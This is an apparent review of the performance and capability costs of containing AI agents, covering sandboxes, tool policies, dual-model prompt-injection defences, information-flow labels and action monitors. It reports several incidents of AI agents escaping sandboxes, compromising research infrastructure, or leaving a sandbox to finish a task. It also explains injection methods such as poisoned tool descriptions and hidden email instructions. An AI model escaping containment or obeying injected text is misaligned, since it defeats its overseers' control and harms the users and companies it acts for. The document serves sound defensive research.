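Sivaraman and colleagues recorded the code that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote for 1,084 data-analysis tasks, then replayed it in Readie and in the sandboxes that came with the tasks. Readie cut total startup time from 1.23 hours to 0.14, or from about four seconds per task to less than half a second. Total time, including startup, fell from 4.40 hours to 3.35, and startup's share of it fell from 28% to about 4%.

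Both sides of the comparison used a sandbox, so neither percentage measures the overhead of sandboxing. Part of the startup time goes to loading packages that an unconfined agent would also need. A replay also leaves out the time the model takes to write the code, so startup would be a smaller share of a real job.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) compares running an agent with and without a sandbox. Yan's system copies the agent's workspace before any command that might change it, and restores the copy if the command fails. Installing a Python package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan reports the overhead as 14.5%, but the extra 1.82 seconds is 39% of the original time.

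Copying a 250-megabyte workspace took most of the extra time. If copying time grows in proportion to size, a five-gigabyte workspace would add about 36 seconds to every such command. A file system that records only the changes could avoid most of this delay. Yan's test machines had one, but the prototype made full copies so that it would also run on machines without one. Restoring files also can't undo anything outside the computer, so it would repair a damaged spreadsheet of invoices but wouldn't reverse a payment.

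### Blocked networks and broken tools

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents. Of these, 26 ran their agents in a sandbox, seven had stopped doing so, and 35 had never tried. Of the 33 who had used a sandbox, eight had trouble getting networking to work, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found sharing files hard or slow. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

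Prasakis recruited people through a professional network, a startup community and university forums, and treats the results as anecdotal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandboxes may well be less common among other users. Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and nine said the benefit didn't seem worth the effort, reasons that have little to do with latency.

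Prasakis also checked five microVM sandboxes for Macs against 23 everyday tasks. Docker Sandboxes and Prasakis's own SideKernel each handled 19, and the other three handled 12. SideKernel's score isn't independent evidence, because Prasakis built the tool to solve the problems the tests cover.

In three of the five sandboxes, a developer couldn't open a new network port while the sandbox was running, so anyone who started a web server inside would have to restart the sandbox to view it from outside. None of the five relayed file-change notifications from the host, which many programs use to rebuild a project automatically.

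People who use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, report similar trouble. In January 2026, threads on the Cursor Community Forum described an agent that couldn't reach a server on its own computer and a terminal that couldn't reach the local network. By May, the forum also had reports of broken domain-name lookup, search commands that hung, and a sandbox process that users couldn't kill even by restarting Cursor. Bug reports don't show how common these problems are, and some may have other causes. Still, a hanging command can delay a developer longer than Sandlock would in months of use.

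Sandbox rules are hard to write in advance because an agent decides what to do as it goes. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions, and in 30.8% of them the agent called for new software packages after its first step. If those packages come from a website that isn't on the approved list, the work stops.

A small configuration mistake can also block many sites at once. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor 2.5* explains that an administrator's list of approved sites replaces Cursor's default list instead of adding to it. An administrator trying to add one site could therefore block all the default ones.

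Sandbox rules also need upkeep. The bug report *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)* describes how Cursor's sandbox could no longer start the standard Mac command shell after Apple released a new version of macOS. The shell had begun requesting hardware details from the kernel, and the rules didn't allow those requests. Editor developers also have to maintain a different sandbox for each operating system. Zed, another code editor, uses Seatbelt on Macs, Bubblewrap on Linux and a Linux layer on Windows, and can't sandbox ordinary Windows shells.

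Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes the problems with a stronger sandbox. The company first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't run, even to help the user find the fault. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop out, so that only the code the agent runs stayed in the virtual machine. It also moved out some tool servers, because inside the virtual machine they broke when it updated and couldn't reach programs on the host.

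The virtual machine also interfered with other safeguards. Companies that wanted to use Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Even when a sandbox works as designed, developers have to spend effort working out how far to trust it. Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's post partly because sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes that judgment hard.

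### Fewer interruptions

A sandbox can also save the user from having to approve many of the agent's actions. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran most commands or used the network. An operating-system sandbox limits the damage a command can do, so the agent can run it without asking. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%.

Cursor had a similar aim. Its *Agent Sandboxing*, published in February 2026, explains that the company chose a sandbox over more detailed lists of permitted commands so that the agent could run commands automatically but without network access. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the two companies started from different permission rules and counted different things.

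Sandboxing could easily save users more time than it adds in computing. Suppose an agent asks for permission 50 times a day and each answer takes the user ten seconds. An 84% reduction would remove 42 of those requests and save seven minutes a day. If the agent runs 1,000 commands a day, Sandlock's 5 ms per command would add only five seconds. But an hour spent repairing a broken connection would cancel more than eight days of savings.

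This is the negative safety tax that some researchers hope for, and as with InstructGPT, it depends on what the sandbox is compared with. Only people who would otherwise answer permission prompts gain from it. Someone who runs the agent in bypass mode already has no interruptions, so they notice only the sandbox's delays and blocked connections. It might still reduce the risk of an accident, but the user won't see that in a day's work.

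Companies also differ on whether the sandbox is on by default. Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal by default and lets the agent ask for more access if it gives a reason. GitHub (2026) offers local sandboxes for its Copilot agent, but users have to turn them on in each session unless their company's administrators enforce them for everyone. Leaving sandboxes off by default suggests that they sometimes break things.

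### Restricting the tools

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, but it won't stop a fraudulent payment if the agent is allowed to use the payment service. Developers can therefore restrict the tools themselves. The simplest method is tool filtering. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model chooses the tools that the task seems to need, and the software removes the rest. An agent summarising the week's invoices would lose its payment tool for that job, so a fraudulent invoice couldn't make it pay anyone.

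Filtering doesn't help when the task needs the dangerous tool. In that case a builder can write a policy, a set of conditions that ordinary software checks before each tool call. Progent, which Tianneng Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way. A policy for the invoice agent might allow payments only to suppliers in the company's books, and only up to $5,000.

Checking such a rule takes almost no computing time, but someone has to write it, and it also blocks legitimate work. If 3 of 100 legitimate invoices come from new suppliers and 2 others are for more than $5,000, the policy blocks all five, so the agent can't complete more than 95% of the payments, however good the model is. The builder could send those five to the bookkeeper for approval instead, which would let the payments go through but give the bookkeeper more to review.

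*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, goes further and restricts an agent's whole workflow so that any untrusted text it has read can't trigger an action with serious consequences. In the strictest pattern, the model only picks an action from a fixed menu and never sees the result. A customer-service agent could send people the right form this way, but the invoice agent couldn't read an invoice.

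In another pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. The invoice agent could plan to fetch the mail, look up the orders and make the payments, and no email could then add a step. But a false account number could still get into a payment. The agent also couldn't handle anything unexpected, such as a supplier's email asking it to fetch the invoice from a website. These designs trade general ability for safety and suit narrow jobs best.

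### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The restrictions rule out more work when more tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on something it has just read. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 published defences and concluded that 34 can't handle such tasks. Those defences accept only actions that follow from the user's request. If the user says "follow the setup instructions in this file", the necessary actions are in the file, so the defence can't approve them.

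Wang and colleagues based that count on how the defences work, and also classified what else the defences require. Of the 41 defences, 33 need extra computation, 18 of them because they rely heavily on an additional language model. Seven require large changes to the agent's structure, and ten need a person to write policies or grant permissions. About half can be added as a separate component without changing the agent.

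To test some of them, the researchers built AgentPI, a set of 200 cases with simulated banking, travel, office and chat tools. The tasks depend on earlier results in five ways. An agent may have to use a tool the user has named, copy a detail into the next tool call, make an if-then decision (such as transferring money only if the balance exceeds $5,000), make a calculation (such as finding the largest payment), or follow instructions in a document on the user's behalf. Each kind of task appears ten times in each setting.

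Eight defences were tested on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Four only change the text the model sees: one repeats the user's request (sandwich), one marks where outside text begins and ends (delimiters), one rewords text, and one adds a warning. The other four are a tool filter, Progent, Task Shield and Melon. The last two check the agent's behaviour with extra model calls. The figures below are percentages of what the agent used without a defence.

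| Defence | Time | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 105% | 107% | 102% |
| Delimiters | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| Paraphrasing | 97% | 101% | 108% |
| Warning | 95% | 103% | 97% |
| Tool filter | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Task Shield | 311% | 178% | 274% |
| Melon | 192% | 213% | 155% |
| Progent | 79% | 104% | 111% |

The changes to the text cost almost nothing and left the agent about as useful as before, but they hardly improved security. Task Shield made the agent take 3.1 times as long. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, Task Shield and Melon each roughly double the token cost, but users would wait much less for an answer with Melon.

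In the table, the agent's running time with Progent is 21% below that of the unprotected agent, but it completed less than 30% of the tasks, even when nobody was attacking it. Wang and colleagues attribute the short running time to early refusal, meaning that the agent stopped as soon as the policy blocked a step.

For example, suppose an agent needs 10 seconds per task. With a safeguard, it finishes half the tasks in 11 seconds each and gives up on the other half after 2 seconds. The average falls to 6.5 seconds, so the safeguard appears to save 35% of the time, even though every finished task takes a second longer.

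Dividing the total time by the number of finished tasks gives a better comparison. If the unprotected agent in AgentPI finished 80% of its tasks and Progent let it finish 30%, the relative time per finished task would be 1/0.80 without Progent and 0.79/0.30 with it. The agent would then take about 2.1 times as long per finished task with Progent, even though its total time was 21% lower.

The token counts leave some doubt about this explanation. An agent that stops early should also read and write less, but with Progent it read 4% more and wrote 11% more. The extra text used to create or apply the policies might hide the tokens saved by stopping early. With the tool filter, both time and tokens fell, which fits early refusal better. But an agent with fewer tools also has fewer tool descriptions to read, so some of the saving may be a real gain in efficiency.

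Even with so much blocked, the agent was still vulnerable to some attacks. Progent and Melon almost eliminated attacks that made it use the wrong tool, but they did little against false information that led it to misuse the right one, for instance by sending a permitted payment to the wrong account. A policy that checks only which tool the agent calls will let that payment through.

These results don't apply directly to the agents of late 2026. A much better model may write more suitable policies or find a permitted way to do something when the obvious way is blocked, but it can't do a task that the policy rules out altogether. The loss might even be larger with better models, because they could otherwise have finished more of the blocked tasks. A person who knows the company's work could probably write a less restrictive policy than the one in the test, though it would take some hours.

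### What weak containment costs

OpenAI had incidents in 2026 that show the risks sandboxes are meant to reduce. According to Prasakis, one of its autonomous agent systems escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghosh mentions that in September a research agent reached an outside chatbot from a training sandbox. Anthropic has also seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task.

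In July 2026, OpenAI paused training for two weeks after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Two weeks is 3.8% of a year, so better containment that prevented one such pause a year could have slowed that training by up to 3.8% without losing time overall. This rough estimate leaves out the engineers' work and the heavier restrictions that followed, as well as harm to other companies, which a developer may not have to pay for. So even considering only its own interests, OpenAI had good reason to accept more delay than the few milliseconds a light sandbox adds.

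### Measuring the cost on current agents

None of these studies ran a current agent on realistic jobs with and without a sandbox. To do so, researchers could give one agent the same tasks in four environments: no sandbox, an operating-system sandbox, gVisor and a microVM. They would run the tasks twice in each environment, once with unrestricted tools and once with a tool policy. The tasks should include software builds that need the network and jobs like those in AgentPI, where the next step depends on what the agent reads. The runs without a sandbox would use disposable computers with harmless test data.

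For each combination, the researchers would report the task completion rate, the tokens used, and the time per finished task, including the model's time. They would run the agent in bypass mode and with permission prompts, since the sandbox's main benefit appears only with prompts. They would also record the hours engineers spend on setup and repairs over several months that include at least one operating-system update.

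Such a test needs more tasks than AgentPI has. If the unconfined agent finishes 80% of its tasks, 200 tasks per environment would reliably reveal only drops of about 12 percentage points or more. Detecting a five-point drop would take about 1,100 tasks per environment, or fewer if the researchers compare results task by task. They would also have to run the agent live instead of replaying recorded code, as the Readie study did. A live run would show whether an agent that meets a blocked connection finds another way to finish the job, and how much extra time that takes.

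## Dual-model designs and tracking of untrusted data

The AgentPI tests showed that tool restrictions rule out many jobs in which an agent's next step depends on something it has just read. A dual-model design is meant to allow some of those jobs by having one model read the untrusted text while another decides what to do. Researchers have measured losses ranging from none to half of the tasks an agent would otherwise finish. Much of that variation comes from which model and rules they used and which unprotected agent they chose for comparison.

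### How two models pay an invoice

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from Harlow Paper, a supplier. The planning model reads this request and calls the mail tool. Ordinary software around the model stores the email's text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, such as email_1.

To find the amount, the planner sends a question about email_1 to the second model, the quarantined reader, which sees the email but has no tools. The software stores the reader's answer in another variable, amount_1. The planner then looks up Harlow's account number in the company's books and calls the payment tool with that number and amount_1. The software fills in the real amount just before the payment goes out.

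Hidden text in the email can still make the reader model return $9,000 instead of $900. But it can't make the agent send the customer list to a stranger, because only the planner can call tools and the planner hasn't read the email.

The design fails when the planner's next step depends on the content of the email. Harlow might write that this invoice replaces last week's and ask the company to cancel the earlier payment first. The planner receives only email_1, so it pays the new invoice and leaves the old payment in place. It could send the reader a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the email requests a cancellation, but only if it generates the question in advance.

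*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how two well-known systems handle this problem differently. Google DeepMind's CaMeL doesn't let the plan depend on results that arrive while the agent is working. Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner open a variable and read the text, but reading it restricts what the agent may do afterwards.

### Trust labels, secrecy labels and two policies

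FIDES decides what to restrict through information-flow control, which means labelling data by trust and secrecy and blocking actions whose data carry the wrong labels. The trust label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The bookkeeper's request is trusted and Harlow's email is untrusted. Data made from both gets the more restrictive label, under what is known as the join rule:

T ⊔ U = U

A summary of the company's books and Harlow's email is therefore untrusted, even if every word of it happens to come from the books.

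The secrecy label can mark data as public or secret, or it can list the people who may read the data. When data with different lists is combined, only the people on both lists may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent is answering unread email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also sent a message. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. It then can't send a reply to Marco without asking, even though nobody has attacked it.

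Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with the tool's policy. Kolluri and colleagues use two policies. The *trusted action* policy allows a call only if the agent decided to make it in a trusted context and any arguments the builder marked as sensitive are also trusted. The *permitted flow* policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. Actions with serious consequences must satisfy the trusted action policy. Tools that send data out may satisfy either policy, so a user can still tell the agent to share a secret as long as no untrusted text has influenced the decision.

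Harlow's payment passes the first part of the trusted action policy because the planner hasn't opened the email. The account number is also trusted, since it came from the books, but the amount isn't. If the builder requires a trusted amount, a person has to approve every payment of this kind. Otherwise, a fraudster can inflate a bill but can't redirect the payment. The two choices produce quite different completion rates with the same models and software.

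Opening the email would restrict the agent more. FIDES combines the labels of everything its planner has seen (*SPA*, 2026), so one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted. Every later payment in that session would then violate the trusted action policy, even payments unrelated to Harlow.

### Counting the approvals on both sides

Earlier systems of this kind reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. Kolluri and colleagues think this comparison is unfair because the protected agent had to finish without human help, and any call that violated a policy counted as a failure. The unprotected agent could take any action, as if a user had approved each one, though a product such as GitHub Copilot would often require the user to click to approve.

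They propose two measures instead. Human-in-the-loop (HITL) load counts approvals only on the tasks the agent completes. TCR@k is the task completion rate when a person may step in at most k times per task. If an agent finishes two tasks without help, finishes a third with two approvals and fails a fourth, its HITL load is 2, its TCR@0 is 50% and its TCR@2 is 75%.

The experiment compares four agents. Basic has no labels and needs approval for every consequential action. Basic-IFC is the same agent with labels, so it needs approval only when a call violates a policy. FIDES also hides untrusted text in variables. Prudentia, the new design, is a version of FIDES whose planner receives the labels and policies and must write a plan before it opens a variable. The results below are averages over five runs with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI.

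| Agent | Completed without help (TCR@0) | Completed with unlimited help | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| Basic-IFC | 35.5% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |

The older kind of comparison would set FIDES without human help (50.1%) against Basic with unlimited human help (62.5%) and show a loss of 12.4 percentage points. FIDES scores 25.8 points higher than Basic when neither gets help, and 1.8 points higher when both get unlimited help.

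With o4-mini, a later model, Prudentia completed 59.4% of tasks without help, compared with 32.8% for Basic and 53.2% for FIDES. Its approval load was 19.2, compared with 48.6 for Basic and 36.8 for FIDES. With unlimited help, FIDES finished slightly more tasks than Prudentia (75.7% vs. 73.2%), but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

No person took part in these tests. The researchers counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed someone would have approved them, since nobody was attacking the agent.

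### A user who never approves anything

As with sandboxes, fewer approval requests don't benefit someone who would otherwise use bypass mode. For that user, the fair comparison is the one Kolluri and colleagues criticise, and their results include the data to make it for four models.

| Model | Basic in bypass mode | FIDES without help | Prudentia without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
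| o3-mini | 62.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

A bypass user who switched to Prudentia would lose almost 30 points with GPT-4o but nothing with GPT-5. Switching to FIDES would still lose them about 15 points with GPT-5, so a better model isn't enough by itself. The planner also has to be given the rules so that it can plan around them, and GPT-4o seems to have been too weak to make good use of them.

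With GPT-5, the approval load also fell, from 52.0 under Basic to 7.3 under Prudentia. If all 97 tasks count equally, that is a drop from about three approvals for every four finished tasks to one for every 11. Allowing a single approval per task raised Prudentia's completion rate to 79.5%, seven points above the unprotected agent's.

That apparent gain calls for the same caution as InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3, because the Basic agent had only a few lines of general instructions, while FIDES and Prudentia had detailed guidance on using their tools. An unprotected agent with equally careful instructions might score higher than 72.3%. In another study, discussed below, an unprotected agent running the slightly newer GPT-5.1 completed 84.75% of AgentDojo. Prudentia's 72.7% is about 12 points lower, but the comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ.

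The planning also uses more tokens. On GPT-4o, the only model with dollar figures, Prudentia cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task, depending on the task type, against 0.4 to 1.1 cents for Basic-IFC. If an approval takes ten seconds and the person earns $36 an hour, each approval costs ten cents. Prudentia needed 15.6 fewer approvals than Basic-IFC over the 97 tasks, which would save 1.6 cents per task, less than the extra 3 to 5 cents it spent on tokens. But an interruption probably takes up more than ten seconds of work, and Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the token bill.

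### One endorsement or ten approvals

Part of Prudentia's advantage comes from asking the user to endorse untrusted text, which can replace separate approvals for each action. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the planner opens the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email. If the user agrees, the software relabels the text as trusted, and the agent carries out the ten items without further questions.

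The agent can also judge that it needs neither. In one test, the user wanted a summary of three appointments and a password reset link. Prudentia planned no consequential actions after reading the text, so it opened the variables without an endorsement and finished with no interventions.

Endorsement saves nine clicks, but the remaining click covers the whole email. If a fraudster has hidden an eleventh item in white text, the user may endorse the email without seeing it, and the agent can then act on it without further approval. Separate approvals would produce a request for the eleventh action, but a user who has just approved ten may not read it closely. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these approval requests to future work, although reducing their number is worth much less if users approve the remaining ones carelessly.

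They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated GitLab and Reddit websites containing hidden instructions. Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals with any of four models. Attacks on Basic succeeded in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, and Basic needed an average of 1 to 3.65 approvals per task. Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as Basic in every case. With o4-mini, for example, it completed 63.9% of the Reddit tasks, while Basic completed 36.1%.

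But the user's only requests in WASP are to post a comment or upvote a post, and an agent can do either without reading anything untrusted. The benchmark therefore leaves out the tasks that are hardest for dual-model designs. Basic also did badly partly because the hidden instructions confused it, so these results don't show that Prudentia would finish more tasks on ordinary websites.

### Why CaMeL loses half its tasks

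*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss for CaMeL, based on tests of several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The table shows completion for runs without an attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.54% | 30.66% | 0.82 |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 0% | 6.09 |
| Progent | 63.42% | 7.17% | 2.60 |
| DRIFT | 58.48% | 1.29% | 2.37 |
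| AgentSys | 64.36% | 0.78% | 3.25 |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it completed fewer than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent and used 7.4 times as many tokens. If the token totals and completion rates come from the same runs, CaMeL used almost 16 times as many tokens per completed task.

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report a similar loss with another model. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, CaMeL completed 30.9% of AgentDojo, against 61.9% for the unprotected agent. To save computing, they limited CaMeL's planner to three tries instead of ten, which they say lowered its result from about 35%. Both groups were promoting their own designs, but the results were nearly the same with two different models, and the retry limit explains only a small part of the gap. CaMeL probably does worse mainly because it fixes its plan too early for many of the tasks.

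AgentSys, Wen and colleagues' own design, allows more flexibility. Before each tool call, the main agent specifies which fields the result should contain, such as a supplier's name as text and an amount as a number. A temporary worker reads the tool's output and returns only those fields. The worker may call more tools, but a separate model first checks any call that could have outside effects. Returning only the specified fields keeps long, irrelevant text out of the main agent's memory, which may explain why AgentSys did slightly better than no defence.

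The gain doesn't hold across models. AgentSys raised completion from 70.86% to 76.68% with GPT-4o but lowered it from 84.75% to 74.87% with GPT-5.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about two points, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, lost almost 12. A stronger model may have less trouble with a cluttered memory, so it would gain less from a clean one but still couldn't see details that the worker leaves out.

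The security benefit also shrank. Hidden instructions succeeded against unprotected GPT-5.1 in only 3.79% of cases, and AgentSys lowered this to 0.28%, a reduction less than an eighth as large as with GPT-4o-mini. In the earlier adoption rule, c rose from roughly zero to 10 points of completion while p fell sharply. Based on these figures, a builder would have a much weaker reason to adopt AgentSys for the better model.

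However, fixed attacks like these can make a model look safer than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks for each defence. Without a defence, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a 2026 model, completed 89.5% of tasks and resisted more than 90% of the standard attacks. A filter that looks for hidden instructions stopped the remaining standard attacks but cut completion to 54.4%, and AutoDojo's new attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The filter lowered completion by 35 points without splitting the agent, so even a large loss from a dual-model design isn't always greater than the loss from the alternative.

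AutoDojo also found that attacks succeed more often when users leave more to the agent. In banking tasks on unprotected Gemini-2.5-Flash, the success rate was 66.7% for the most open-ended requests and 13.9% for fully specified ones. Open-ended requests are also the most likely to require a planner to read untrusted text, so keeping that text from the planner reduces capability most on the tasks that are most vulnerable to attack.

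Progent's results depend heavily on the tasks and policies. On AgentDojo, it left task completion almost unchanged at 63.42%, but the same model using Progent finished less than 30% of AgentPI's context-dependent tasks. Builders could reasonably expect the AgentDojo figure if their agent mostly fetches and copies information, but should expect something closer to the AgentPI figure if it follows instructions in documents.

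### Poisoned tools and isolated planning

FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. A fraudster who can write a tool's description can exploit that assumption, because the planner reads the descriptions to decide which tool to use. For example, a backup tool's description could tell the agent to email account details to an outside address before any payment, and the agent might obey without ever using the backup tool.

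*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called Tool-Guard. All the tools start in one group. When two model-based checks reject a proposed call as off-task or suspicious, the software moves the called tool into a second group. From then on, it runs the planner twice for each step, once with each group's tool descriptions, so that a poisoned description in one group can't influence how the agent uses tools in the other. The agent keeps all its tools, which helps preserve the completion rate.

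Tool-Guard increased token use on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini by about 45%, from 0.84 million to 1.22 million, and made the run take about 3.7 times as long. The two planning calls split the tool descriptions between them, which probably limits the extra tokens, but each step still has to wait for more model calls. That delay would matter little in an overnight invoice run, but a person waiting for an answer would notice it.

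Shi and colleagues measured 3.07 million tokens for Progent and 3.45 million for DRIFT, compared with 2.60 and 2.37 million in Wen and colleagues' tests. The two groups' unprotected agents used almost the same number of tokens, so the difference must come from how each group set up the defences. The measured overhead of such a design can evidently vary by almost half, even on the same benchmark with the same model.

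### Longer jobs

Most AgentDojo tasks need only a few tool calls. People now give agents jobs that need dozens or hundreds, and each extra call is another chance for untrusted text to enter the planner's context.

If a single agent reads one untrusted document at a random point in a job, the untrusted label spreads to an average of 1.5 later tool calls when the job has four calls, and 9.5 when it has 20. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated the same problem for teams of agents that share a job. They generated 500 random tasks of each size, from 4 to 20 tool calls, marked one call in each as sensitive, and counted the calls that introduced or carried that label.

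Some of this spread is unavoidable because later steps use the sensitive result. The rest comes from how the agents are connected, and it grew with the length of the task. In tasks with 20 calls, four of them sensitive, the avoidable part was about five percentage points when every message went through a central coordinator and three when the agents formed a ring. Letting all the agents talk directly removed it, but the number of connections to watch then rises from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. Even the best arrangement left many calls with the sensitive label. The simulation used no language model, and a labelled call may still be allowed, so these figures measure the share of calls that could be blocked, not the share of tasks that would fail.

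One remedy is to keep the label from reaching the main agent. In *APPA* (2026), an agent that needs to read risky text starts a temporary copy of itself. The copy reads it, returns an answer in a fixed form and disappears, leaving the original's labels unchanged. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks and let no attack succeed in 1,320 protected runs. If those runs were independent, the true success rate for such attacks is probably below about 0.23%.

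Hu and colleagues tested longer tasks, using 232 software bugs and GPT-5.2. The unprotected agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs but also followed 97% of the malicious instructions hidden in the bug reports. GPT-5.1's good resistance on AgentDojo therefore doesn't carry over to every kind of work. A strict dual-model version fixed none of the bugs, but its acting model couldn't read the bug report or receive any message about it, so the result is weak evidence about CaMeL or FIDES.

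Twin Agent, their own design, lets the reading model send a hint of up to 100 characters before each step. This brought the success rate back to 62.5% at about twice the cost per bug. None of the standard attacks worked, but when the researchers tailored attacks to Twin Agent, 11 out of 232 (4.7%) succeeded. The design relies on persuasive attacks being hard to fit into a short message, and it offers no formal guarantee. That would be a serious weakness for the invoice agent, since a false account number fits easily into 100 characters.

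AgentSys also seems to cope fairly well with somewhat longer tasks. Wen and colleagues divided AgentDojo into tasks with up to three tool calls and tasks with more. Compared with the unprotected agent, AgentSys completed about 11% fewer of the short tasks and 29% more of the long ones. Their report that the unprotected agent's performance falls by 57% from short tasks to long ones is misleading, because the two figures behind it, 44.46% and 19.08%, are shares of the whole benchmark and add up to the agent's overall score of 63.54%. Part of the difference between them may reflect how many tasks fall into each group.

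Short benchmarks can easily miss a loss that grows with the number of steps. Suppose a dual-model design adds a 1% chance of failure at each step. Over three steps, the agent loses 3% of its tasks, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation between runs. Over 100 steps, it loses 63% of its tasks.

A useful test would therefore compare a dual-model agent with an unprotected one, both built on the same current model and given equally detailed instructions. It would give them similar jobs of 5, 20 and 100 tool calls, with and without steps that depend on untrusted text, and report TCR@k, approvals per finished task and tokens at each length. If the dual-model agent completes the same fraction of the unprotected agent's total at every length, developers can plan for that loss. If the fraction falls as jobs get longer, the design will become harder to accept as people hand over longer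 jobs.

### What the guarantees leave out

FIDES and Prudentia guarantee that untrusted data can't trigger an action that the policies forbid. This guarantee doesn't cover a planner that misunderstands a bookkeeper and pays the wrong supplier. Kolluri and colleagues accept that labels can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on ordinary mistakes. A company that wants both protections may have to keep some of the approvals that the labels were meant to replace.

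An agent can also pass harmful information to the user without taking any forbidden action. In the password test, the mailbox held one message from the service's own address and another from a similar-sounding name at aol.com. Prudentia opened the right one. If it had opened the other, the policies wouldn't have stopped it from giving the user a fraudulent link, because showing text to the user doesn't count as a consequential action.

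The guarantee also depends on correct labels and policies. GitHub's server for agents marks material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest colleague or an attack pasted into a private repository. Some newer systems use more detailed policies for each tool, but *SPA* points out that their security then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

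### What companies have shipped

Microsoft included FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes it as an experimental feature that builders have to switch on. Once on, it hides untrusted text from the main model by default, which adds the cost of a second model call. If the builder turns hiding off, the model reads the text directly and FIDES treats the rest of the run as untrusted.

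FIDES treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. This makes it easier to adopt because existing tools keep working, but an unlabelled mail tool could let a fraudster's message through as if the owner had written it. Microsoft has asked builders whether they would accept a stricter default. It also advises them to stay with ordinary tool calls if labelling would slow down a prototype.

Whoever connects the tools does most of the development work. For each tool on an outside server, a developer using Microsoft's labelling gateway has to describe the format of the tool's results, write a function that carries labels from inputs to outputs, and write or choose a policy. At an hour per tool, AgentDojo's 76 different tools would take almost two working weeks, and any new or changed tool would mean more work. GitHub's command-line coding agent also has experimental support for labels, again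 off by default, but its built-in policies cover only some of the tools on GitHub's own server.

Google uses a smaller part of this idea in its Chrome browser agent, whose design it says was partly inspired by CaMeL. The main planner still reads untrusted web pages, which Google acknowledges makes it inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of each proposed action and can veto it. The agent can therefore respond to whatever it finds on a page, which avoids the largest loss in CaMeL's test results. However, users have to rely on the critic's judgment instead of a fixed rule like CaMeL's.

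## The cost of monitors that check each action

Monitors such as Google's User Alignment Critic add computation and delay to every action they check, and they sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for the actions that one such monitor, now used in the company's coding agent, wrongly blocks or allows.

### What auto mode checks

In auto mode, a second model called the classifier decides whether the agent may take actions that a person would otherwise have to approve. Many actions never reach it. The agent can read and search files without a check, and can do anything the user's rules permit. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because the most damaging commands would then skip the classifier. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because programmers can see and reverse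 those edits later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and work that the agent hands to other agents.

An invoice agent built this way could look up orders and fill in a local spreadsheet at no extra cost, but it would have to wait for the monitor's decision before making each payment.

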